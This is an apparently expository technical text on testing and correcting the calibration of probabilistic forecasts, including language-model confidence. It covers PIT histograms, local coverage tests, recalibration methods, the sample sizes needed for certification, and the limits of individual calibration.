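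A correction that works on one set of questions can also fail on another. Qwen3-8B answered 21% of the PopQA questions correctly and 83% of the MMLU questions. When Fedorova and colleagues fitted corrections on PopQA and applied them to MMLU, the pooled correction worsened the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.439 and the topic correction worsened it to 0.432. The correction based only on reasoning worsened it only to 0.240. It also transferred better than the combined correction in 11 of the 12 pairings of benchmarks. If a developer has corrected a system's confidence, the evaluator should therefore test the corrected confidence on the kinds of question that users will ask, with graded cases that the developer has not used.

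## Testing numerical forecasts by kind of case

A numerical forecast can be wrong in more ways than a stated probability. It may be too high or too low, its range may be too wide or too narrow, or it may be wrong only about extreme values. A conditional check of numerical forecasts therefore has to compare whole distributions within each kind of case.

The simplest test is to draw a separate PIT histogram for each kind of case. In Example C, the system always states the same mixture, whether the outcome's standard deviation is 1 (easy cases) or 3 (hard cases). If q is the mixture's u-quantile, the chance of a PIT value of at most u is Φ(q) for an easy case and Φ(q/3) for a hard one. The table gives the resulting shares for the lower half of each histogram, and the upper half is a mirror image of the lower.

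| PIT value | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.5% | 19.5% | 10% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 7.5% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 12.7% | 7.3% | 10% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 14.4% | 5.6% | 10% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 14.9% | 5.1% | 10% |

The histogram is hump-shaped for easy cases and U-shaped for hard ones. The middle eight bars of each histogram give the coverage of the 80% interval, which is 99% for easy cases and 61% for hard ones. Each group's cumulative distribution departs from the diagonal by up to 0.121. By the Kolmogorov–Smirnov formula, about 130 cases from either group are enough to detect a departure of that size.

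If a language model states only a 90% interval, the evaluator can't draw a full histogram but can still count how many outcomes fall below and above it. A correct central interval leaves 5% of outcomes below it and 5% above. If 1% of the outcomes in a group fall below and 9% fall above, coverage is 90%, but the forecasts for that group are too low.

Errors can also cancel within a group. The unfocused forecaster, whose forecast is half a unit too high or too low depending on a coin toss, has a flat histogram for every state of the weather. However finely an evaluator sorted the days by weather, they would miss the error, and they would have to sort by the forecast to find it.

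### Grouping by the forecast itself

Auto-calibration is hard to check when forecasts are whole distributions, because exactly the same forecast is rarely made twice. Statisticians have therefore defined weaker conditions that each involve only one feature of the forecast.

Threshold calibration uses the probability F(t) that the forecast gives to values of t or less:

P(Y ≤ t | F(t)) = F(t) for every t.

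For a single threshold, such as 100 guests at a conference, this is an ordinary reliability diagram for the statement "at most 100 people will come".

Quantile calibration uses the forecast's quantiles. If q is the value that the forecast gives as its α-quantile, and outcomes are continuous, the condition is

P(Y ≤ q | q) = α for every α.

For example, the outcome should be 500 or less in 90% of the cases where the system gives 500 as its 90% quantile.

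Gneiting and Resin show that quantile and threshold calibration are equivalent for forecasts with continuous, strictly increasing cumulative curves over a shared range, under one further technical condition. Auto-calibration implies both, and they imply the standard checks, a uniform PIT and marginal calibration in the narrow sense. None of these implications holds in reverse.

One of their examples passes both of the weaker checks but fails threshold calibration. The forecaster spreads its probability over three adjoining intervals. For a threshold in the middle of the second interval, it sometimes gives a 62.5% probability that the outcome will be below the threshold, but the outcome is below it in only 55% of those cases. When it gives 37.5%, the outcome is below the threshold 45% of the time.

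The unfocused forecaster fails quantile calibration. When its median is 2, either the morning's weather is μ = 1.5 and the coin flip raised the forecast, or μ = 2.5 and the coin flip lowered it. The first case is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely, so the forecast is usually too high, and about 65% of outcomes fall below the median. When the median is −2, only about 35% do. Averaged over all medians, 50% of outcomes fall below the median.

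Even passing both checks does not guarantee auto-calibration. In a counterexample from Gneiting and Resin, two forecasts have identical cumulative curves up to a certain value. Below that value, both checks pool the two forecasts, so opposite errors can cancel.

With discrete outcomes, the order only partly holds, and a forecast can be quantile and threshold calibrated without having a uniform PIT. Resin and colleagues have since adopted a simpler definition of quantile calibration that also covers discrete outcomes. It requires that the outcome fall below the stated α-quantile with probability at most α, and at or below it with probability at least α.

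Both conditions take a lot of work to check, because each threshold or quantile level needs its own diagram. Threshold calibration also suits a weather service better than a test of a language model, since a threshold of 100 has no common meaning in a batch that mixes wheat prices with conference attendance.

An evaluator should compare each outcome with its own forecast, by computing PIT values within each group of equally wide forecasts. For Hamill's three students, this would separate the one whose ranges are too wide from the other two. Gneiting and Resin point out that a perfect forecaster can fail a simpler test, which collects all the forecasts with a stated standard deviation of 1 and checks whether the outcomes also have a standard deviation of 1. The ideal forecaster in the weather simulation always states a variance of 1, but the outcomes have a variance of 2 because the weather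 also changes from day to day.

### A kernel test of auto-calibration

Tsyplakov proposed an early test of auto-calibration that checks whether PIT values are correlated with some feature of the forecast, such as its mean. It would detect the unfocused forecaster, whose PIT values tend to be low when its forecasts are high. But *Nonparametric Distribution Regression Re-calibration* notes that the test is not consistent, so it would miss some miscalibrated forecasts however large the sample.

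The same paper uses a consistent test that Widmann and colleagues introduced in 2021. For each case, the evaluator takes the forecast Q and the outcome Y, then draws an artificial outcome M at random from Q. If the forecasts are auto-calibrated, the pairs (Q, Y) have the same joint distribution as (Q, M). The test measures the distance between the two distributions.

It does so with kernels, which are functions that score how similar two things are. Let k₁ score the similarity of two forecasts and k₂ the similarity of two values, and let a dash mark a second, independent case. Multiplying the two kernels gives a squared distance of

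E[k₁(Q, Q′) × {k₂(Y, Y′) + k₂(M, M′) − k₂(Y, M′) − k₂(M, Y′)}].

The factor k₁ gives the most weight to pairs of cases with similar forecasts, so the test doesn't need identical forecasts. Suppose two forecasts are both narrowly centred on 100 and both outcomes are near 130. The real outcomes resemble each other, and so do the artificial ones, but the real ones don't resemble the artificial ones, so the pair adds to the distance. With suitable kernels, the distance is zero only if the forecasts are auto-calibrated. *Fast and Scalable Score-Based Kernel Calibration Tests* (2025) proposes faster tests of this type.

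The evaluator can't tell from a single distance whether the ranges are too wide, too narrow or off-centre. Like the quantile and threshold checks, the test uses only forecasts and outcomes, so Example C's system passes it.

### Testing the forecast at each input

To detect Example C's error, a test has to use the features of the case. Zhao and colleagues proved that a system can ignore most of those features and still have uniform PIT values when all cases are pooled. They also proved that the PIT values at any given input x are uniform if and only if the forecast there is the true distribution.

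The calculation that introduced the PIT already shows that a correct forecast gives uniform values. For the converse, suppose the PIT is uniform at x, so that P(F̂(Y | x) ≤ α | x) = α for every α. Pick any value y and set α = F̂(y | x). If F̂ is continuous and strictly increasing in y, then F̂(Y | x) ≤ F̂(y | x) exactly when Y ≤ y, which gives

P(Y ≤ y | x) = F̂(y | x).

The theorem is hard to apply directly because an evaluator usually has at most one outcome for any given input. Zhao and colleagues get around this by treating the problem as a regression, which borrows information from similar inputs. Their Local Coverage Test works as follows:

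1. Take graded cases that played no part in building the forecaster, and compute their PIT values.
2. Choose a grid of levels α, such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. For each level, record a 1 for every case with a PIT value below α and a 0 for every other case.
3. At each level, train a regression to predict these ones and zeros from the inputs. Its prediction r̂_α(x) estimates how often outcomes at x fall below the forecast's α-quantile.
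4. Calculate T(x), the average over all levels of (r̂_α(x) − α)².
5. Replace the PIT values with random numbers between 0 and 1, keep the inputs, repeat the regressions and recalculate T(x). Do this many times.
6. The p-value at x is the share of these simulated values of T(x) that exceed the real one.

Step 5 shows how large T(x) tends to be by chance when every forecast is right. Suppose Example C has 500 cases of each kind and difficulty is the only input, so the regression just takes group averages. With the nine levels above, T is about 0.0076 for both groups, whereas chance alone would give an average of 0.0004.

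The evaluator can also test the whole system at once by averaging T(x) over all the test cases and comparing the average with its simulated values. Zhao and colleagues recommend running this global test first and looking at individual inputs only if the system fails it. For tests at many inputs, they advise a standard correction for false alarms. They also advise choosing the regression method that predicts best on separate data, because better predictions make the tests more sensitive.

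A low p-value at x means that the forecast is wrong somewhere near x, not necessarily at x itself. Dey, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prove in *Conditionally Calibrated Predictive Distributions by Probability-Probability Map* that the p-values are approximately valid when the regression uses only cases within some distance of x and the forecast is right throughout that neighbourhood. Tree-based methods can limit the regression to nearby cases. If a regression draws on distant cases, a forecast error in one part of the input space can produce low p-values in another.

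The evaluator plots r̂_α(x) against α to find out what is wrong with the forecast. The curve in this local P-P plot lies on the diagonal if the forecast is correct. If the curve is above the diagonal, too many outcomes fall low in the forecast distribution, so the forecast is too high. An S-shape means the range is too wide or too narrow. For a hard case in Example C, the curve passes through (0.1, 0.195), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.805), above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, because the range is too narrow. The simulations from step 5 also give a band within which the curve could stray from the diagonal by chance.

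### Results on simulated data and galaxy images

Zhao and colleagues first tried the method on a problem where they knew the outcome's true distribution. Each case had two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with a correlation of 0.8, and the outcome was normal with mean x₁ + x₂ and variance 1. One forecaster used both inputs and the other used only x₁. On 200 test cases, both had PIT histograms consistent with a uniform distribution. The global test rejected the forecaster that used only x₁ (p = 0.004) and did not reject the other (p = 0.894).

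The local tests then showed where the rejected forecaster went wrong. It used only x₁, and the best guess for x₂ given x₁ is 0.8x₁, so its forecasts were about right near the line x₂ = 0.8x₁ and got worse further away. The p-values followed this pattern, and the P-P plots showed that the forecasts were too low on one side of the line and too high on the other.

Another experiment used artificial 20-by-20-pixel images of galaxies. The researchers created four equally large populations of galaxies with different shapes and gave each its own distribution of redshifts. One distribution was normal, two were skewed and one had two peaks. They trained a neural network that could output only normal distributions. The network failed the global test (p < 0.001), and the local tests showed that it was adequate for the population with normal redshifts and poor for the other three. The regression used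 the images as inputs, so it didn't need labels showing which population each galaxy belonged to.

In a last experiment, which is closer to the certifier's problem, a network estimated a galaxy's angle of rotation. Ninety percent of the galaxies were nearly round and 10% were elongated. The researchers chose the network that did best on a standard overall measure of fit, but it still failed the global test. The local tests showed that the failure came from the elongated galaxies, for which the network's estimates were severely biased. An average over all the galaxies gives that group only a tenth of the weight.

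### Reshaping forecasts locally

The regression in the Local Coverage Test also shows how to correct the forecast. The pooled recalibration of Kuleshov and colleagues replaces F̂(y) with R(F̂(y)), using one curve R for every case. Dey and colleagues use a curve that depends on the input:

F̃(y | x) = r̂(F̂(y | x); x).

Here r̂(α; x) is the estimated share of PIT values at or below α for cases like x. If the estimate is exact, the corrected forecast is the true distribution, by the argument used for the converse above. In Example C, the stated 10% quantile is −2.58. The correction relabels it as the 19.5% quantile for hard cases and the 0.5% quantile for easy ones, which are its true levels. Dey and colleagues estimate all levels in a single regression, with α as an extra input, and later work calls the method LADaR.

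One of the redshift programs described earlier, trainZ, gives every galaxy the same forecast. Its PIT values are already almost uniform, so pooled recalibration would leave the forecast nearly unchanged. Dey and colleagues instead corrected it locally, using about 44,000 galaxies with known redshifts. Its conditional density loss, where lower is better, fell from −0.83 to −10.71, slightly better than the −10.60 of FlexZBoost, the best of the original twelve programs. Some of the corrected forecasts had two peaks, and galaxies with similar brightness and colours did cluster around two redshifts.

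All of the corrected program's information about individual galaxies came from those 44,000 cases, so the correction had in effect become a new forecaster. Few evaluators of language models have that many graded answers.

In simulations with 90% prediction ranges, Dey and colleagues compared their method with several that guarantee coverage over the pool. With 2,000 or more cases, only theirs consistently reached 90% coverage across the whole range of inputs. The method requires the original forecast to give some probability to every value that could occur. If a forecast gives no probability to values above 500 and the outcome is 600, relabelling its quantiles cannot reach 600. Dey and colleagues suggest artificially widening such forecasts before applying the method.

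Extreme outcomes are harder to correct. If 200 graded cases resemble the one at hand, a correct 1% quantile should have about two outcomes below it, which is too few to estimate a curve from. Cucuzzella, Izbicki and Lee (2026), in *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps*, therefore allow only curves of the form

G(α) = 1 − (1 − α^a)^b.

With a = b = 1, the curve leaves the forecast unchanged. The method learns how a and b should vary with the input, so cases in the middle of the distribution help determine the correction in the tails. It can provably estimate much smaller probabilities than an unrestricted curve can if the true correction is close to this form. Otherwise, some error remains however much data there is.

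They tested both versions on day-ahead forecasts of hurricane strength. The starting forecasts were normal distributions of fixed width around the US National Hurricane Center's forecasts. They fitted the corrections on 171 storms from 2000 to 2015 and tested them on 95 later storms. The unrestricted version increased the typical error of the point forecast from 12.11 to 12.96 knots, while the restricted version reduced it slightly, to 12.05. The restricted version improved the forecasts by only 1% on a score for whole distributions, but by 18% on a version of that score that counts only the top 5% of forecast errors.

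Cucuzzella and colleagues recommend the unrestricted curve for larger samples and for forecasts from generative AI models. *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series* (2026) uses a local PIT correction for a different purpose, to correct the distortion caused by training a neural network on data that deliberately overweight extreme events. The method uses one classifier for each PIT level.

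### Correcting towards auto-calibration

*Nonparametric Distribution Regression Re-calibration* aims at a target between pooled recalibration and a correction at every input. Jung, in *Calibration*, a set of draft slides, sets out the procedure:

1. Split the data into training, calibration and test cases.
2. Train a forecaster on the training cases.
3. Have it make forecasts for the calibration and test cases.
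4. On the calibration cases, train a second model to predict the distribution of the outcome from the first model's forecast.
5. On the test cases, replace each forecast with the second model's prediction.

The second model makes its prediction by weighting the calibration outcomes by how similar their forecasts were to the new forecast. Unlike earlier methods with the same aim, it does not assume that the calibration error has a particular mathematical form.

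The method can improve the unfocused forecaster's forecasts, which pooled recalibration leaves unchanged because their PIT values are already uniform. When the forecaster's median is 2, it gives equal weight to normal distributions centred on 1.5 and 2.5, but the correct weights given that forecast are 88% and 12%. With enough data, the second model would learn these weights.

The researchers compared their method with pooled PIT recalibration and other corrections on 11 datasets, using four types of forecasting model, and report that it consistently did better than earlier methods. They measured how often the corrected forecasts passed the kernel test of auto-calibration over repeated random splits of the data. A pass means little on the smallest dataset, which had only 31 test cases, but the largest had 4,573. They also scored the accuracy of the corrected distributions, because the kernel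 test checks the property that the method is designed to produce.

They split a forecaster's expected score into three parts that correspond to those of the Brier score, and call the part that corresponds to grouping loss "lack of sharpness". Their correction removes only calibration error, so it would not help in Example C, where all the avoidable error is lack of sharpness.

| Correction | What it can depend on | Effect in Example C |
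|---|---|---|
| Pooled PIT recalibration | The quantile level | None |
| Recalibration to auto-calibration | The whole stated forecast | None |
| Local reshaping | The quantile level and the inputs | Corrects both kinds of case, if the inputs reveal difficulty |

*Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) proposes a correction that conditions on the outcome instead. Its theoretical guarantees apply to the data used to fit the correction, so a user would still want to test the corrected forecasts on new cases.

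### Using these tests on a language model

The experiments above used simulations, data on galaxies and storms, and standard regression datasets, and none involved a language model. *QuantSightBench* does check language models conditionally, by breaking down interval coverage by number of search rounds, but this is the simplest kind of conditional check, with a few groups and one confidence level.

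An evaluator can run the Local Coverage Test with only a few quantiles from the model, because a PIT value is below α exactly when the outcome is below the forecast's α-quantile. If the model states its 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles, the evaluator can test those five levels without guessing the shape of the distribution between them. Because PIT values have no units, the same regression can cover prices, dates and attendance figures.

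A model can also answer the same question many times, and the share of its answers at or below the true value is an approximate PIT value. *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators* (2026) describes a correction for forecasts that consist only of such samples. The correction reweights the existing samples, so it works poorly at very high coverage levels, which would require values outside their range. Its guarantee holds for the pooled cases, not for each input, and according to the paper, simply giving nearby cases more weight can lose even that guarantee.

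Choosing x is harder. For a galaxy, x is the image the forecaster saw. For a language model, x would be the full text of the question, but a regression cannot learn from a few hundred texts unless they are summarized in some way. If the summary is a topic label, the test compares PIT histograms by topic, and if it is a difficulty rating, the test checks for the hard-easy effect. An embedding, a list of numbers representing a text's meaning, avoids predefined groups. But questions about the populations of a famous city and an obscure village may have similar embeddings, even though the second is much harder.

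The result depends heavily on which inputs the test uses. If Example C's easy and hard cases were equally common in every topic, PIT values would look uniform in every topic when topic was the only input. A pass therefore shows only that the forecasts have no detectable error related to the chosen inputs. A crude summary of the inputs does not create false failures, because a PIT that is uniform at every full input is also uniform within any group that depends only on those inputs. Cucuzzella and colleagues warn that reshaping a forecast to correct it can make it worse if the calibration data lack an important input.

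A language model can give different forecasts when asked the same question twice, but the theorem of Zhao and colleagues assumes that the input determines the forecast. A model whose range is randomly too high on one run and too low on the next could behave like the unfocused forecaster, with PIT values that are uniform for every question even though every forecast is wrong. The evaluator can guard against this by adding the forecast's median and width to the inputs, so that the regression also tests for errors that depend on the forecast.

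Before relying on a pass, the evaluator can check whether the test would detect the kind of error they are concerned about. They draw artificial outcomes from the model's own forecasts, so that every forecast is correct by construction, and then move the outcomes for hard questions further from the forecast median. If the test does not detect this planted error, a pass on the real outcomes is little evidence that the model is calibrated on hard questions.

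## How much a finite test can establish

Suppose the insurance office checks 40 answers about unusual policies, all stated at 80% confidence, and finds that 28 are right. Accuracy is 70%, ten points below the stated confidence. A significance test at the 5% level doesn't reject calibration, because a calibrated system would get 28 or fewer right about 9% of the time. The evaluator can truthfully report "no significant miscalibration", but the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 55% to 82%, so the system could be as much as 25 points overconfident.

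If a system passes whenever the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy is not statistically significant, smaller tests are easier to pass. With ten answers, hardly any gap would be significant. A certificate must instead require evidence that the gap is small enough. The evaluator sets the largest gap that users can tolerate, and the system passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that tolerance. Statisticians call this an equivalence test.

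Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, recommend such an inverted test, where the hypothesis to be rejected is that the gap exceeds some small ε. They also describe the opposite problem with ordinary tests, which reject nearly every model in large samples, including good ones. In their example, a standard test clearly rejected a model that predicted low birth weight, but their confidence band for it included the diagonal at every stated probability and was narrow for the small probabilities that mattered most.

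The clerk needs only a one-sided test, because underconfidence at 95% or above lets no extra errors through. The office can rule out accuracy below 95%, with 95% confidence, if it grades 59 answers and finds no errors, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. A system that is right 97% of the time would pass this test only about 17% of the time. To give such a system an 80% chance of passing, the office would have to grade about 630 answers and allow some errors.

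### How many cases a test needs

The number of cases needed to detect a gap depends on the stated probability p, the true accuracy q and the power, which is the chance that the test finds a gap that is really there. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power,

n = [(1.96 √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(q(1 − q))) / (p − q)]².

At a stated confidence of 80%, detecting the 15-point overconfidence in Example A takes about 63 hard questions. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 530. A 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5 points takes 1.96² × 0.16 / 0.05² ≈ 250 cases.

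These numbers apply to one group of cases at one level of stated confidence. With 20 groups and 10 confidence levels, the evaluator needs the full number of cases for each of the 200 combinations.

| Aim, at a stated 80% | One combination | All 200 | All 200, corrected for many tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a 15-point gap | 63 | 12,600 | 31,000 |
| Detect a 5-point gap | 530 | 106,000 | 268,000 |
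| Interval of ±5 points | 250 | 50,000 | 172,000 |

The totals are only a guide, because the number of examples needed changes with the stated probability. They also assume that the evaluator can choose questions to fill each combination equally. If a combination makes up one case in a thousand and questions arrive at random, collecting 250 examples takes about 250,000 questions.

Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose 250 questions come from 25 policies, ten to a policy, and errors on the same policy have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, so the 250 answers provide about as much information as 89 independent ones.

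An interval of plus or minus 5 points can certify a tolerance of 5 points only if the observed gap is exactly zero. For a perfectly calibrated system to have an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator needs about 670 cases in that combination.

### Searching for faults and certifying their absence

If an evaluator runs 200 tests at the 5% level on a perfectly calibrated system, about ten will give false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test is run at the 0.025% level. The last column of the table uses this correction. A less strict alternative limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps, which suits an evaluator who plans to retest every reported gap on new questions.

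An evaluator can certify that all 200 gaps are within the tolerance without correcting for multiple tests, provided the evaluator issues the certificate only if all 200 equivalence tests succeed. If the certificate is false, at least one gap is too large, and the test of that gap has at most a 5% chance of succeeding. The chance of a false certificate is therefore at most 5%.

Requiring a pass in every combination makes good systems harder to certify, because they have to pass 200 times. For a perfectly calibrated system to have an 80% chance of passing everywhere, the evaluator needs about 1,750 cases per combination, or 350,000 in all. An evaluator who instead certifies whichever groups happen to pass does need the correction, since each extra group adds another chance of a lucky pass.

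Repeated attempts also make a false certificate more likely. If each attempt carries a 5% risk of one, a developer who submits 14 bad versions has about an even chance of getting at least one certified, even if every attempt uses new questions. The evaluator should record failed attempts and tighten the threshold as they accumulate.

### What pooling and smoothing assume

Most evaluators cannot grade hundreds of thousands of answers, so they combine data from similar cases. Merging ten confidence levels into two cuts the number of answers required by a factor of five, but errors in opposite directions can then cancel within each merged level. A statistical model can instead pull each group's estimated gap towards the average of all groups, which reduces noise if the groups are similar. It pulls the estimates for small groups the most, so a rare kind of policy with a large gap may be given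 an estimate close to the average.

Dimitriadis and colleagues assume only that accuracy never falls as stated confidence rises, so the average accuracy of answers given with 70% to 80% confidence is at least the accuracy at 70% and at most the accuracy at 80%. Every run of neighbouring confidence levels therefore gives an upper bound on accuracy at its lowest level and a lower bound on accuracy at its highest. The method computes exact binomial bounds for all the runs, divides the permitted error rate among them, and keeps the tightest bounds at each level.

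With ten distinct levels there are 55 runs and 110 bounds. The resulting band holds at all levels at once, but Dimitriadis and colleagues say it needs at least 5,000 observations to be usefully narrow. The assumption would fail if a language model's "100%" answers were less reliable than its "95%" answers. The upper and lower bounds may then cross, in which case the evaluator would notice the failure. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) constructs similar bands, and the inverted test, for predictions of averages such as expected counts.

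Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023) prove in *T-Cal* that when stated probabilities vary continuously, a finite dataset can reveal miscalibration only if the gap between stated probability and actual frequency changes smoothly enough with the stated probability. A gap that swings rapidly between overconfidence and underconfidence averages out in any bin that holds enough cases to measure. Their test uses several bin widths and corrects each estimate for the error that chance adds. They object to the common use of 15 bins for every model and dataset, because detecting a gap that changes less smoothly requires narrower bins.

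The same difficulty applies to summary measures. Rossellini and colleagues prove that if a procedure uses n cases to guarantee a low ECE for every possible distribution, its forecasts must usually take at most about n² distinct values. Confidence stated in round figures easily meets that condition, but token probabilities may not.

The restriction does not apply to the cutoff calibration error, which is measured over ranges of stated probability. With 95% confidence, its estimate is within 22.4/√n of the truth for any distribution. Narrowing that margin to 5 percentage points takes about 200,000 cases, although the proof's constant is loose and typical errors are probably much smaller. Bairaktari and colleagues show that if the measure is raised to a power, so that it protects every user and not only those with sensible policies, halving the error takes eight times as many cases instead of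 four.

### Why no test can verify every single forecast

More graded cases would reduce all the problems described so far. But no test, however many cases it uses, can verify individual calibration, which requires the stated distribution to be right for every input. Zhao and colleagues prove this in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, which also contains the example of the bank and its loan applicants.

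Their Proposition 1 concerns a deterministic forecaster, which always gives the same forecast for the same input, and a population in which no input repeats. For any pass-or-fail test on a finite set of graded cases that the forecaster passes with probability κ above zero, there is another population with the same inputs where the forecaster is badly miscalibrated at every input and still passes with probability at least κ.

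The proof builds the second population from the first:

1. For every possible input, draw one outcome from its true distribution and fix it permanently. Call the result a frozen world.
2. Pick a frozen world at random and draw a test set from it. No input repeats, so each case shows a single draw from the true distribution, and the test set looks exactly like one from the original population.
3. The probability of passing, averaged over all frozen worlds, is therefore κ, so in at least one of them it is κ or more.
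4. In that world every outcome is certain, so every forecast that spreads its probability over a range is wrong.

"Badly" here refers to the area that Zhao and colleagues measure between the cumulative distribution of the PIT at an input and that of a uniform PIT. When the outcome is certain, the PIT is always the same number c, and the area is [c² + (1 − c)²] / 2, which is at least ¼.

The same argument works for right-or-wrong answers. If a system always states 80% confidence and each answer has an 80% chance of being right, no test can distinguish this from a case where 80% of the questions always get a right answer and the rest never do.

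That frozen world is close to the real one for questions with settled answers. A model that always gives the same reply about flood cover under a certain policy is either always right about it or always wrong. Individual calibration would then require it to state 100% confidence if the reply is right and 0% if it is wrong, which amounts to requiring it to determine the answer with certainty. The clerk can reasonably settle for confidence that is right on average, given the information that the clerk and the system have about the policy. Running the model repeatedly on one question shows how much its answers vary, but the correct answer is the same in every run.

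Liu, Cai and Li (2023), in *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods*, object that the proof relies on outcomes with no spread, whereas the PIT is meaningful only for continuous outcomes. This objection is weak, because Zhao and colleagues note that the proof also works for outcomes with a sufficiently small spread. A better objection to the proof is that frozen worlds are implausible, since nearly identical inputs in them can have very different outcomes. An evaluator who assumes that similar cases behave similarly can rule them out.

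Requiring calibration in every large group, instead of at every input, does not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues prove that the second population also contains a badly miscalibrated group with at least half of the cases. This group is either the inputs whose outcomes fall in the upper half of their forecasts or those whose outcomes fall in the lower half. The group is legitimate because the input determines the outcome in a frozen world, whereas an evaluator could normally dismiss it as grouping by outcome. However, nobody could name the group in advance.

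### The price of covering every subgroup

A developer might hope to guarantee good intervals for every subgroup even if no test could confirm them. Barber and colleagues show how long the intervals must be for such a guarantee to hold under every possible distribution. Earlier work had shown that a guarantee at every single input requires intervals of infinite average length when inputs vary continuously, so they relaxed the target to 95% coverage in every subgroup that holds at least 10% of cases.

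An interval with 99.5% coverage overall has at least 95% coverage in every subgroup that contains at least 10% of the cases. It misses at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if every miss fell in one subgroup with 10% of the cases, the miss rate there would be at most 0.5% / 10% = 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method with the subgroup guarantee can do meaningfully better than this crude solution. For normally distributed errors, a 99.5% interval is about 43% wider than a 95% one, and the difference is larger for distributions with heavier tails.

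Width is the right thing to compare because coverage alone is easy to fake. A system that randomly gave the range "any number at all" 95% of the time and an empty range otherwise would have a 95% chance of covering the outcome in every individual case, yet its ranges would give the user no information about that outcome.

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, derive the impossibility of conditional coverage from classical results about hypothesis tests, so the impossibility is not specific to one prediction method. They also give a case where conditional coverage is possible, entirely because of an assumption about the outcomes. If outcomes follow a linear formula plus normal noise of constant variance, the textbook regression interval has exactly its stated coverage at every input.

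### Restricting the groups

Barber and colleagues also have a positive result for developers who commit to a limited family of groups. The developer sets aside graded cases and, for each group, finds how wide the interval has to be to cover the required share of that group's cases. A new case gets the widest interval required by any group it belongs to.

Whether the intervals stay useful depends on the family's VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the groups can divide in every possible way. The intervals are close to the best of their type if the VC dimension is well below δn / log²(n), where δ is the smallest group's share of cases and n is the number of cases set aside. A family of twenty named groups has a VC dimension of at most 4, so with δ = 10%, and ignoring constants, it starts to meet this condition at around 2,500 cases.

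If the groups are instead all the balls in a 1,000-dimensional text embedding space, the VC dimension is 1,001 and the same calculation gives about two million. A guarantee is therefore realistic for named groups of policies but not for "any set of similar questions", so the user has no protection for groups that nobody listed.

Recent work considers every input but guarantees less about each. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, shows that 95% pooled coverage implies, with no further assumptions, that at least 90% of inputs have coverage of at least 50%. If more than 10% of inputs had coverage below 50%, they alone would push the pooled miss rate above the permitted 5%.

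A second bound uses V, the variance of coverage across inputs. At least a share 1 − δ of inputs then have coverage of at least

0.95 − √(V(1 − δ)/δ).

Colombo estimated V at between 0.007 and 0.015 on four standard datasets. At V = 0.009, 90% of inputs would have coverage of at least 66%. But the rigorous version of this bound for estimated variances requires a limit on the error in estimated coverage at every input. If that limit is 5 percentage points, the bound falls below zero and is uninformative. The evaluator would therefore need to know conditional coverage quite precisely before the bound could help establish it.

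Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, average the miss rate over the neighbourhood of each input and control the overall size of these local rates. Their guarantee is exact for finite samples and needs no assumption about the distribution. If the root mean square of the local miss rates is at most 5%, then at most 1% of neighbourhoods can have a miss rate of 50% or more, because 0.05² / 0.5² = 0.01. A 5% limit on the ordinary average would allow up to 10%. The user still can't tell which neighbourhoods are bad, and a small pocket of hard cases can go undetected in a neighbourhood of mostly easy ones.

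### Assuming smoothness

Liu and colleagues get closer to individual calibration by assuming that the quantiles of the prediction error change gradually with the input. Their method estimates these quantiles from past errors on similar inputs. They prove that the typical error in the estimated quantile shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+2)), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of input features. No method can achieve a faster rate under the same assumption, and without the assumption the error can shrink arbitrarily slowly.

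Because of the exponent, each extra feature greatly increases the number of cases needed to reduce the error. Halving the error takes 8 times as many cases with one feature, 16 times with two and about 4,000 times with ten. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar rate for its local method, and still uses pooled calibration as its main framework, partly because real inputs often have many dimensions or no clear structure.

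The smoothness assumption, that similar questions have similar error rates, is doubtful for a language model, because a question about a famous city and a similar one about an obscure village can have very different error rates. An evaluator who relies on this assumption should at least include the rarity of the subject as a feature.

### Randomising the forecasts

Zhao and colleagues propose a different way around their impossibility result. Their proof covers only deterministic forecasters, so they train a forecaster that also receives a random number r and shifts its stated distribution according to r. Individual calibration then means that, for each input, the PIT is uniform over the random draws of both r and the outcome. An evaluator can use ordinary data to check a sufficient condition for this, which is that the PIT is close to r in nearly every case.

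On data about crime rates in US communities, training for this property reduced miscalibration in the worst groups, even though the researchers did not name the groups in advance. But it also made the forecasts less sharp.

The property is weaker than it sounds because it describes the procedure that generates the forecasts, not the forecast a user receives. Averaging several of the random forecasts destroys it. A useless forecaster can also have it. For example, if a forecaster answers every question about conference attendance with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is a million, centred at a random point on the same scale, its PIT is almost exactly uniform for every conference. Zhao and colleagues therefore reward sharpness too, and say that the method works best when the outcome itself has little randomness and most of the uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned.

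### Systems fitted to the test

A developer who knows the test can design a model to pass it. Rossellini and colleagues describe a procedure that checks a model's calibration and, if the model fails, replaces it with a constant forecast equal to the average outcome. The resulting forecast is certain to be calibrated, or nearly so, but may be useless.

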